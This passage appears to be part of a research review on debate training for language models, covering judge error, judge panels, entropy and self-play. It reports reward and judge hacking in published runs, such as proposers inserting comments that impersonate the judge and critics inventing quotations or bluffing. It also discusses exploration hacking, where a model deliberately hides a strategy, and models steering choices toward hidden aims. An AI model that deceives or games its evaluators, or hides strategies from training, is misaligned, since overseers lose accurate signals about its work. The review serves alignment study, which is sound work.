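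Sampling more answers, unlike sampling more votes, raises the chance that one of the answers will trigger an error in the judge. If 1 per cent of a model's answers do so, a set of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such answer. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed a simplified model in which a reward guides the choice among k candidate answers. More candidates reduced the final error when the reward was close to the truth, but eventually increased it when the reward was far off. They also found a best number of candidates in experiments with language models on school maths problems.

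### Panels of different judges

Judges with different biases might correct errors that repeated votes from a single judge cannot. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On each of 1,000 items, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people.

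The number of independent votes to which a panel of k judges is equivalent is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The first five judges already provided 1.96.

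The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent on these items, and it beat the panel on two similar datasets and on a benchmark of preferences between answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

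The panel was still 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge, which was right about 67.5 per cent of the time. That makes a panel useful to a designer who has no labelled examples and so may not know which judge is best. Some of the correlation between judges may reflect ambiguous items, but Kohli found only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. The judges did not read debates, in which a good critic might point out errors they would otherwise share.

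Simple ways of making the judges less alike did not work. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 and rewording the prompt each left 2.17 effective votes. Asking the judges for reasoning lowered the figure to 1.94, because their errors became more correlated. Using only the best judge from each family gave 1.93. Established methods for weighting votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

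As with the two judges in the previous section, drawing one panel member at random for each debate gives the same expected reward as averaging the whole panel. The reward is noisier, but each debate needs only one verdict. Suppose a trick makes three of nine judges accept an answer that all nine would otherwise reject. The answer then gets an average reward of 0.33 under a random draw or a panel mean, and zero under a majority vote. If the trick works on five judges, the average reward is 0.56 under a random draw or a mean, and 1 under a majority vote. A majority vote therefore protects better against weaknesses that fewer than half the judges share, but worse against more common ones.

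Language-model judges share some weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that, on average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 80.6 per cent of answers that consisted of only a symbol or a stock opening phrase, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8 per cent and GPT-4o accepted 14.6 per cent. A judge drawn at random from these three would accept such an answer 54 per cent of the time.

*AgentTune* (2026), a training system for AI agents, varies the judge's prompt instead of the judge model. It draws the prompt at random on every call so that the model being trained cannot adapt to one wording. This could remove an advantage that depends on the wording, but not a bias that the judge shows under every prompt.

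### Panels as a training reward

Reward models are networks trained to predict human preferences. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that training a language model on the combined scores of several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Combining scores worked better when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some forms of hacking persisted in both cases because all the reward models made similar errors.

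There is much less evidence about panels of prompted language-model judges. Gupta and Joshi's review of research up to September 2026 discussed two studies of ways to combine such judges, including Kohli's. Neither study used the combined verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes panels of judges or prompts as future work. It also found that models trained against a single reasoning judge learned to write answers that misled other strong judges too, which is a reason for caution about panels.

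Choosing a better judge may help more than adding similar ones. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small models against single frozen judges in 12 combinations. For each judge, it measured the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Judges with a higher chance were hacked less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The interval was wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, and the largest judge had only 8 billion parameters.

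### Order and context

A designer can remove some systematic errors after learning what triggers them. Suppose a judge prefers the better of two answers 90 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second. If the better answer always comes second, averaging repeated verdicts only estimates 0.5 more precisely. With four votes in each order, the better answer's share of the votes averages 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.146. Choosing the order at random for each of the eight votes gives the same average but a slightly larger standard deviation, 0.162, so balancing the order is better than randomising it.

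The method of combining the two orders also affects accuracy. When Llama 3.1 8B could choose either answer or a tie, Wang and colleagues got 56.7 per cent accuracy by combining its most likely verdict from each order, and 73.1 per cent by averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict. If the judge preferred a different answer in each order, the first method ignored which preference was stronger.

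A panel of judges doesn't necessarily remove order effects. All nine of Kohli's judges favoured the answer labelled A in the preference test, although the prompt told them to be impartial. Swapping labels is easy when a judge compares two finished answers, but reversing the turns in a debate requires a new debate, because a critic's reply makes sense only after the solution it criticises.

Context effects are harder to balance. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked six judges whether AI responses in 500 scenarios broke any of 57 rules. The judges assessed the rules one at a time and all together, giving each verdict five times at temperature 1. In one published example, an AI told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this broke a rule against encouraging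 illicit behaviour when given that rule alone, but not when given all 57.

The overall verdict contradicted the separate ones in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of scenarios with two rules and 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Random error could explain part of this increase, because one mistaken report of a violation is enough to create a contradiction. If each separate verdict had a 1 per cent chance of such a mistake, there would be a 44 per cent chance of at least one mistake in 57 verdicts. Averaging the contradiction rate over five samples does not remove this effect.

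Verdicts on individual rules give clearer evidence of systematic error. Depending on the judge, 65 to 79 per cent of the rules showed a statistically significant change between the two settings, almost always towards leniency. When the judges listed a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list, so they were combining their verdicts correctly but judging individual rules differently in the longer prompt. Repeating that prompt would measure the leniency more precisely but would not remove it.

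Making the judge go through every rule reduced contradictions for three models and increased them for two. Training worked better for the one large judge Liao and colleagues tried it on, lowering its contradiction rate from 70.9 to 37.5 per cent on new scenarios. The training rewarded agreement with the original judge's rule-by-rule verdicts, so it made the judge more consistent but did not show that those verdicts were right.

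## Sampling and variety among language-model debaters

A debater can learn from the judge's verdicts only about the arguments it makes, however good the judge is. Debaters therefore have to sample different arguments.

### Groups that teach nothing

Each update compares several attempts at the same turn, so it learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Suppose each of a critic's attempts either wins or loses outright, and wins with probability p. The chance that n attempts include both a win and a loss is

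1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a debater wins each attempt with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a win and a loss is 99 per cent at p = 0.5, but only 34 per cent at p = 0.05 and 8 per cent at p = 0.01. A rare win has a large effect because a single win in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, while each of the seven losses has an advantage of −0.38.

A designer can make unlikely attempts more common by raising the debater's sampling temperature T. Suppose a critic's first word determines its line of attack, and at T = 1 it chooses among three attacks with probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent. At T = 0.6, the third attack appears about once in 1,850 attempts instead of once in 100. At T = 1.5, it appears about once in 25, but many other unlikely words, including mistakes, also become more common.

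A temperature that is too high or too low can leave a group of answers without a useful signal. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) explains that a high temperature can produce groups in which every answer is wrong, while a low one produces nearly identical answers. In its experiment, an early version of a 32-billion-parameter model learned maths more slowly when trained at a temperature of 0.6 than at 1.0. Both versions were tested at 0.6.

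### The chance of finding a flaw

Variety matters most for the critic, which may have to search for a single flaw. If each critique finds the flaw with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent critiques finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each critique independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw, at least one of eight critiques will find it 57 per cent of the time, and at least one of 32 will find it 97 per cent of the time. In training, each critique gets its own verdict, so the update can reinforce even a single success. After training, a judge could read all the critiques, or a designer could submit only the most persuasive one (best-of-N).

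Reading more critiques also exposes the judge to more bad ones. Suppose each critique of a correct answer has a 2 per cent chance of misleading the judge, and the judge rejects an answer if any critique convinces it. The judge's discriminating power J then rises and falls with the number of critiques:

| Critiques read | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 0.08 |
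| 8 | 57% | 15% | 0.42 |
| 19 | 86% | 32% | 0.55 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 73% | 0.27 |

The formula also overestimates the chance of finding a flaw when p differs between flaws. Suppose a critic finds half of all flaws with probability 0.2 and never finds the others. Its average p is still 0.1, but eight critiques find a flaw only 42 per cent of the time, and no number of critiques can raise that above 50 per cent. The samples are correlated, because a critic that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again.

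Experiments on maths problems suggest that training may not remove this limit. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, whose advantage formula appears in the introduction. They sampled 64 answers to each problem before and after training, at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Training made the models more reliable on problems they already solved some of the time, but didn't significantly increase the number they solved at least once in 64 attempts. After training, the model they studied most closely solved only two new problems in a subset of the training set and no new ones in the test set. A critic trained in the same way might find familiar kinds of flaw more often without finding new kinds.

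### How training uses up variety

Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's choices more predictable. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the relationship between a word's probability and its advantage. Rewarding a word that is already likely concentrates the distribution, while rewarding an unlikely word spreads it out. For example, if a critic chooses one attack 80% of the time and another 20%, raising the first to 85% lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.42, while reducing it to 75% raises the entropy to 0.56. A capable model's likely words are usually also its better ones, so entropy falls on average.

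In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, GRPO removed nearly 90 per cent of the model's entropy. The trained model also learned poorly when they moved it to a second task, whereas models trained with methods that preserved entropy could keep learning. This matters for debate because each debater's task changes whenever its opponent improves. A critic that has settled on one attack may be slow to find another after the proposer learns to answer it.

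Part of the loss of variety comes from clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move a word's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent in each direction, a word with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, while a word at 90 per cent can rise to 100. A training recipe called DAPO raises the upper limit to 28 per cent, so the probability of rare words can rise more in each round.

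Software details such as rounding can determine whether entropy rises or falls during training. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to a common 16-bit format made updates reach the upper limit too early, which lowered entropy. After they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise format, entropy in one DAPO experiment rose instead of collapsing. They suggest that a numerical fault caused the collapse described in some earlier reports.

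A fall in entropy can be harmless, since a model that stops making mistakes also becomes more predictable. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that entropy did not predict accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it solved 71 per cent of problems on a standard maths test. Under every method, entropy at the end of training was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones. But every model they could assess had lost some variety among its correct solution strategies.

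Petrenko and colleagues, by contrast, found that runs with more entropy over the whole of training usually ended with higher accuracy. The link was stronger on tasks with software tools than on maths, which they think the model's earlier training had already covered heavily. Yu and colleagues tested only maths, with one run per method, so the two results may not conflict. For a critic, the useful quantity is the number of different flaws it looks for, because a critic can have high entropy just by rewording the same minor objection.

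### Why entropy bonuses are hard to set

In the small games discussed earlier, an entropy bonus of 0.05 to 0.2 helped players settle near equilibrium. The bonus must be set much more cautiously for language models. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) compared its own method with a bonus of only 0.001. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), small bonuses did not prevent entropy collapse, while a bonus of 0.1 made answers suddenly longer and less accurate. Moderate bonuses improved accuracy on a harder set of problems but reduced it on an easier one.

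A large vocabulary explains much of the difference. Suppose a critic has two good words and 100,000 useless ones. Splitting its probability evenly between the good words gives an entropy of 0.69. Putting 90 per cent on one good word and spreading the other 10 per cent over the useless words gives 1.48, so the bonus is about twice as large for occasional nonsense as for a real choice between attacks. At that rate, a critique of 100 words would contain about ten useless ones. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) shows more formally that an entropy bonus puts much of its pressure on very unlikely words, and can push a model towards choosing words uniformly at random.

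The right setting also depends on the training questions. *Magistral* (2025) describes two runs with a 3-billion-parameter model and the same entropy bonus. Entropy fell when the model trained on maths alone and rose out of control when the data also included coding. Raising the upper clipping limit worked better in both cases. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments in which an ordinary bonus gave almost no improvement over plain GRPO. It proposes counting entropy only over a smaller set of words and adjusting the bonus automatically.

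A common solution is to adjust entropy automatically, but researchers disagree about the target. The Skywork report describes a bonus that changes with the gap between current entropy and a chosen minimum. Petrenko and colleagues try to hold entropy at its initial level, doubling their correction when entropy is too low and halving it when entropy is too high. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* argues for a target below the initial level, because some loss of entropy is part of learning.

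Alternatives to an entropy bonus can also fail. According to *POPE* (2026), a higher upper clipping limit can make entropy explode on hard problems, where the updates raise the probability of rare successful attempts without making any of them likely. Another method, Clip-Cov, limits updates for the words that contribute most to the collapse in entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, reports that Clip-Cov kept entropy steady after no setting of an ordinary bonus had proved stable. But in one run by Yu and colleagues, a model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent accuracy within 400 steps, as its answers reached the length limit without giving a final result.

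In debate, the entropy a debater needs depends on its opponent, which none of these experiments covers. An entropy target that suits the start of training may therefore be wrong later. Counting the distinct objections a critic raises would measure variety more directly than average entropy per word.

### Varied opponents in self-play

Changing the opponent can also preserve variety, because an opponent that learns will eventually defeat a repeated trick. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One model played both sides at a temperature of 1.0, with no penalty for moving away from a reference model. Each match used one of the three games, chosen at random.

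One experiment compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. The model trained against a fixed Gemini model won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5 per cent at step 384, but its reasoning improved less than under self-play. Training against an opponent that moved at random did even worse and collapsed. The theorem about random critics doesn't apply to these games because they lack the special format it relies on.

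In self-play, the model won between 50.9 and 52.3 per cent of games against a version from 16 steps earlier. Liu, Yu and colleagues present this as evidence that the games stayed challenging as the model improved. But the win rate is weak evidence of progress, because two equally matched players would also win about half their games if neither was improving. Tests outside the games are better evidence, and one 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent.

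If the proposer wins 70 per cent of debates, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its average reward is 0.4 and the critic's is −0.4. An update that compares both with zero will reinforce most of what the proposer writes and discourage most of what the critic writes, whatever its quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore subtracted a separate running average from the reward for each role in each game. In their most important ablation, which removed this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its maths accuracy fell from 35 to 12 per cent. Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids the problem by comparing each solution or critique only with other versions of the same turn.

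Safety training is a closer parallel to a critic and a proposer. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes requests meant to provoke a harmful reply and learns to answer them safely. Each attack starts from one of 26,000 prompts, half of them harmless so that the defender can't win by refusing everything. Both roles reason in private, and a penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

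When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a frozen defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of attacks, and their variety was equivalent to 4.6 equally common tactics, compared with 1.9 against the frozen defender. The attacks were least varied when the private reasoning was removed.

Self-play also produced a better defender. On a set of difficult attacks, the original 14-billion-parameter model gave a harmful reply 74 per cent of the time. Training it on a fixed set of attacks lowered this to 51 per cent, and self-play lowered it to 27 per cent. The gap was smaller when training also included ordinary examples to preserve conversational quality, with rates of 50 per cent for fixed attacks and 37 per cent for self-play. By analogy, a critic that trains against a frozen proposer may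 settle on one objection, and a proposer that trains against a fixed set of critiques may respond poorly to new ones.

### Opponents from earlier in training

A debater that faces only the latest version of its opponent can forget how to beat older ones. Suppose a proposer could revive an old trick that gains it 10 points of winning probability against current critics, which have forgotten the answer, but costs it 50 points against older critics. If a share s of its opponents comes from earlier in training, the trick changes its average winning probability by

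10(1 − s) − 50s

points. This is negative when s is more than one sixth, so a modest share of old critics is enough to discourage the trick.

Training against past opponents doesn't necessarily stop players from circling an equilibrium. In the two-step game, the critic's lean towards one step pushes the proposer towards the other. If past critics favoured neither step on average, drawing half of the opponents from the past halves this push but adds no pull towards even odds. The circling then slows but doesn't stop, as with random flips of the verdict.

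OpenAI used a varied set of opponents in a very large training run. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find inputs that make other models disobey their instructions. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of strategies. Training against many defenders, including past models, encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. Many attacks that worked on one defender failed against another, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its opponents.

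Wallace and colleagues also paired attackers and defenders from different points in a self-play run. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so there was little sign of forgetting. But this result doesn't separate the benefit of past opponents from the benefit of having more opponents. As with a panel of judges, the benefit comes from having different opponents, not from drawing them at random.

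### Whether training removes the noise

When one network plays both debaters, they may give the same answer, which leaves the judge nothing to decide. A designer could feed each debater random numbers to make their answers differ, but the debaters may learn to ignore the numbers during training, because the numbers contain no information about the question and most random changes to a good answer make it worse. Even when a random change makes an answer correct, the debater may lose early in training because it hasn't yet learned to defend that answer.

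Much of the evidence on entropy supports this objection. Qin and colleagues found that sampling temperature hardly affected their models' accuracy after GRPO, an effect they call "temperature distillation". *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that the variety of a model's outputs converged to about the same level regardless of the training temperature. In the safety experiment, the attacker trained alone turned most of its thousands of different starting prompts into the same kind of attack.

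None of these results shows that models ignore randomness completely. A model can be equally accurate at every temperature and still word its answers differently, and *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* reports that variety converges to a common level above zero. The self-play attacker also kept several tactics without added noise. Training seems to remove variety that doesn't increase reward and to keep at least some of the variety that helps against an adapting opponent.

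When the critic reads the answer before responding, the proposer often gains nothing by being unpredictable, so the effect of any noise fed to it is likely to fade during training. Designers who need two different answers could discard identical pairs and sample again. If the debaters agree 95 per cent of the time, this takes about 20 pairs of answers per usable debate. It also provides no training on questions where both debaters always give the same wrong answer. An entropy bonus that shrinks over time would use less compute, but it would have the problems described above.

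### Arguments that training never tries

Proofs about debate describe what happens when both players have found good strategies. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), UK AISI sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on such a proof. One of its four main claims is that training has come close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with another strategy, even one it has never tried. Even if rewards have stopped rising, the debaters may only be at a local equilibrium, where small changes in strategy don't help but larger ones might.

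Ordinary sampling can miss a good argument if it is rare enough. An argument with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a million attempts. An argument with a one-in-a-billion chance has only a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in the same number of attempts. A model could also keep an argument rare on purpose. UK AISI calls it exploration hacking when a model avoids a high-reward strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never use a counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about.

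The safety case treats exploration hacking as the main threat to reaching a global equilibrium, but calls this judgement "mostly a hunch". It also says nobody yet knows how to guarantee enough exploration. One suggestion is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much better the best one does, which would give a lower bound on what the trained model should be able to find. Another is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward barely falls, that reward probably didn't depend on the critic overlooking something.

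Training the critic further, like other tests, gives only a lower bound on exploitability. A critic that shares the proposer's aims could also hold back during the test. Raising the temperature does little to prevent this, because a model that recognises the start of an unwanted argument can steer away from it over many later words.

Exploration helps only if the judge rewards the right things. UK AISI notes that more exploration doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes when the reward is bad, and extra attempts give a debater more chances to trigger the judge's systematic errors.

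### Random choices as a safeguard

When many answers would earn nearly the same reward, a model could choose among them to serve a purpose of its own. Pfau and Irving (2025) give the example in *Unexploitable search* of a model that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice could be sound while the model consistently avoids mentioning something the researchers have overlooked. They propose making the model choose randomly among good answers, so that its choices can't serve a hidden aim.

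An entropy bonus is a poor way to produce useful variety because it rewards every kind of variety equally. A program with 50 variables and two possible names for each has 2⁵⁰ versions. A model could choose the names at random, earn a large bonus and still include the same security flaw every time.

Pfau and Irving instead propose a game between a writer and a checker:

1. The checker secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs as harmful.
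2. The writer produces an output without seeing the test.
3. If the test doesn't flag the output, the writer wins.
4. If the test does flag it, the checker wins only by producing a similarly good output that passes.

A writer that always favours one kind of output loses, because the checker can choose a test that flags it. With unlimited computing power, the writer does best by picking uniformly among all high-reward outputs. If every harmful output has a harmless alternative of similar quality, at least half of the writer's outputs will then be harmless. The checker could define its tests with short prompts, which would focus the game on differences that people can describe rather than on variable names.

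The proposal is for settings where harm requires many choices to all go the harmful way. If a plan needs ten independent choices to go that way and each does so half the time, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. A safe choice half the time is not nearly enough where one harmful output could cause a disaster.

One commenter on the post objected that the game could make a harmless model worse, because the checker could invert a test for harmful outputs and use it against a writer that was always harmless. The post's defender replied that harmless answers vastly outnumber harmful ones, so a harmless writer is already close to the random ideal. The defender was fairly confident that the game could stop a writer from repeatedly serving the same hidden aim, but doubted that it could bring the total rate of harm close to zero.

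The commenter preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a human would write, which would discourage strange choices directly. But the penalty needs human examples and may keep the model near human ability. Pfau and Irving published no experiment with their game. They suggested starting with a model trained to write insecure code and testing whether the game returns its rate of flaws to normal.

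### Randomness in training and in use

A designer can use different temperatures during and after training. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained at 1.0 and tested reasoning at 0.6. DeepNash went further and removed unlikely moves during play. Lowering the temperature is reasonable if sampling was only meant to help the model discover good arguments, because the lower temperature mostly removes unlikely words, many of which are errors.

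Setting the temperature to zero is less safe when the randomness is part of the debater's strategy. In the two-step game, a proposer that leaves the first step weak 51 per cent of the time is almost impossible to exploit, and the best critic earns only 0.02 per debate. At a temperature of zero, the same proposer always leaves the first step weak, and the best critic earns 1. Unexploitable search would fail in a similar way, because a model that always gave its most likely answer could make the same harmful choice every time.

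Training and use are also no longer separate if training continues after deployment. In UK AISI's safety case, developers continue debate training on the questions the model receives after deployment, to keep the error rate from rising. The debaters would then have to keep trying new arguments while people relied on their answers. A developer could reduce this conflict by sampling extra attempts for training and giving users a separate answer sampled at a lower temperature. But the training attempts would no longer match what users receive, so the developer would have to measure the error rate again at the lower temperature.

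## What debate training runs show

A debate training run combines a judge that makes both random and systematic errors with two debaters that keep adapting to each other. Researchers have published only a few such runs with language models. In some, a critic kept a weak judge's judgments informative for longer. In others, the critic learned to mislead the judge, or the players learned almost nothing. No published run appears to have deliberately varied the amount of randomness, so the evidence about whether it belongs in the judge or the debaters is mostly indirect.

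### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained the same Gemini model in three ways. In the first, the judge read only the proposer's solution. In the second, it also read a critique. In the third, a program compared the proposer's final answer with the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve. The table shows peak accuracy on questions not used in training.

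| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6 |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7 |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3 |

Adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. With the judge alone, the proposer's reward kept rising after its accuracy peaked and began to fall, whereas with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more updates. This second difference matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so needs a method that does little harm if training runs too long.

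Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's usefulness with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is a rescaled version of discriminating power J:

MCC = J × √(c(1 − c) / (q(1 − q)))

c is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, and q is the share the judge accepts. If three quarters of the answers are correct and the judge accepts 80 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, J is 0.5 and the MCC is 0.46. In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily without a critic but held up much longer with one.

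Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A trick like this can work on almost any question. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training questions, judge hacking sped up, and they concluded that skill at convincing the judge carries over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill.

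The size of the critic's benefit is less certain than it appears in the table. Of the four runs with a critic, three used word limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and the fourth used a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues pooled them because they behaved similarly. They calculated a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Smaller updates could delay judge hacking by themselves, so the critic may not account for all of the benefit.

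### Keeping the critic in check

The critic could also hack the judge. It was prompted by default to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward whenever the judge rejected one. Late in training, it behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the proposer. Prompts had little lasting effect on the proposer either. A proposer initially prompted to give wrong answers learned to ignore those instructions and reached a similar peak accuracy.

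Word limits stopped the critic from winning through length alone. With a 150-word limit, it still used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. The limits also left it less room to explain a subtle error.

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also tested debates that could end in a draw and debates with a frozen critic. Neither did better than the judge alone. The researchers took this as a sign that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. They also tried training without a critic by showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. With the same total number of verdicts, the proposer hacked the judge sooner than in ordinary training. Comparing solutions trained the proposer towards the judge's preferences more efficiently, but those preferences depended on more than correctness.

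Another experiment weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations and bluff about errors, and it easily swayed the judge. Adding a reply from the proposer raised accuracy almost to the level of the standard judge with a single critique. The extra turn had made no difference with the standard judge. The weaker judge may also have been less consistent, but this experiment can't separate the effect of inconsistency from that of poorer reasoning.

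### Testing for cycles

To test whether the debaters were still adapting to each other, Kenton and colleagues paired versions saved at points 5 per cent apart in a training run with a 100-word limit. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer for roughly the first 25 per cent. After that, neither pattern was consistent.

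The two-step game shows how this test can detect a slow cycle around the equilibrium. In such a cycle, each new proposer does better against the current critic because it has just adapted to that critic, and each new critic does better against the current proposer for the same reason. Both sides would therefore seem to improve for as long as the cycle lasted. In the real run the improvement stopped, which is evidence against a slow cycle.

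The test could miss a faster cycle. If the players completed a cycle in 10 per cent of the run, versions saved 5 per cent apart would be at opposite points in it. The later version would then do better against a given opponent only about half the time, which would also look like an inconsistent pattern. Because the test covers only neighbouring versions, it also can't show whether a late critic has forgotten how to answer a trick from early in training.

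### Better answers from a less accurate judge

Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment, run by another team at about the same time, the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes the result the same way.

The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the task was competition maths. The published results come from a single random seed. The critic learned to condemn almost every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic agreed with the proposer at first and then attacked in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected correct solutions more and more often, though this happened more gradually when the judge was as capable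 as the debaters.

A proposer can learn from such a judge because each update compares its solutions with one another. Suppose the proposer is right 90 per cent of the time, and the judge at first accepts 80 per cent of correct solutions and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The critic then learns harsh attacks that cut these rates to 30 and 5 per cent. The judge's accuracy falls from 79 to 36.5 per cent, but a correct solution is six times as likely to win as a wrong one. J, the gap between the two acceptance rates, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, so the proposer learns more slowly but in the same direction. The critic's reward doesn't keep J positive, though, and attacks that made it negative would train the proposer to produce wrong solutions.

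A developer who needs only a better proposer could discard the critic and the judge after training, so the judge's decline would matter little. But a developer who wants to use a debate to check whether a particular answer is correct could not rely on this judge.

Kenton and colleagues suggest one reason for the different results. The other team's model had already mastered most of its questions, so that team limited how long the model could reason. Kenton and colleagues' model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. The two experiments also used different judges and limits on the critic, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

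### When the judge doesn't use a good critique

A critic may learn to recognise errors more easily than it learns to convince a judge of them. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and used the correct answers to train two critics from the same starting model. The first was rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong itself, and learned to do so reasonably well. The second was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, and improved only slowly.

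The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that its initial verdict may have been too hard to change. They tested neither explanation. Varying the number of votes could help to tell them apart. If a good critique raises the chance of a right verdict from 50 to 60 per cent, the average of eight votes has a standard deviation of about 0.18, which easily hides the difference. With 128 votes, the standard deviation falls to about 0.04, and the critic should learn much faster.

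If the judge is hard to persuade, the same critique might raise that chance only from 2 to 3 per cent. All eight votes would then be wrong about 80 per cent of the time, whichever critique the judge read, so most critiques would earn the same reward. More votes would measure the small improvement more precisely, but they wouldn't make the judge easier to persuade.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied how judges use critiques, without training any models. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer unopposed. They tested five pairs of debater and judge models on 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles, and scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

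Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and had no detectable effect in the other two. A simpler judge prompt cut the largest programming gain from 14 points to 7. In the pairs where debate helped, it mainly reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 points. Rebuttals after the first critique changed little.

In all three successful pairs, and in neither of the others, the critic classified answers better than the judge did on its own, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. When a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model judged without a critic, it did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, compared with only 16 to 31 per cent when a critic was present. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But if a judge tends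 to accept or ignore critiques without checking them, the error is systematic, and extra votes won't remove it.

Within each pair, both formats used the same temperature, so a change in sampling noise can't explain the gains. Replacing one judge with a model as capable as the debaters cut the benefit of debate from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

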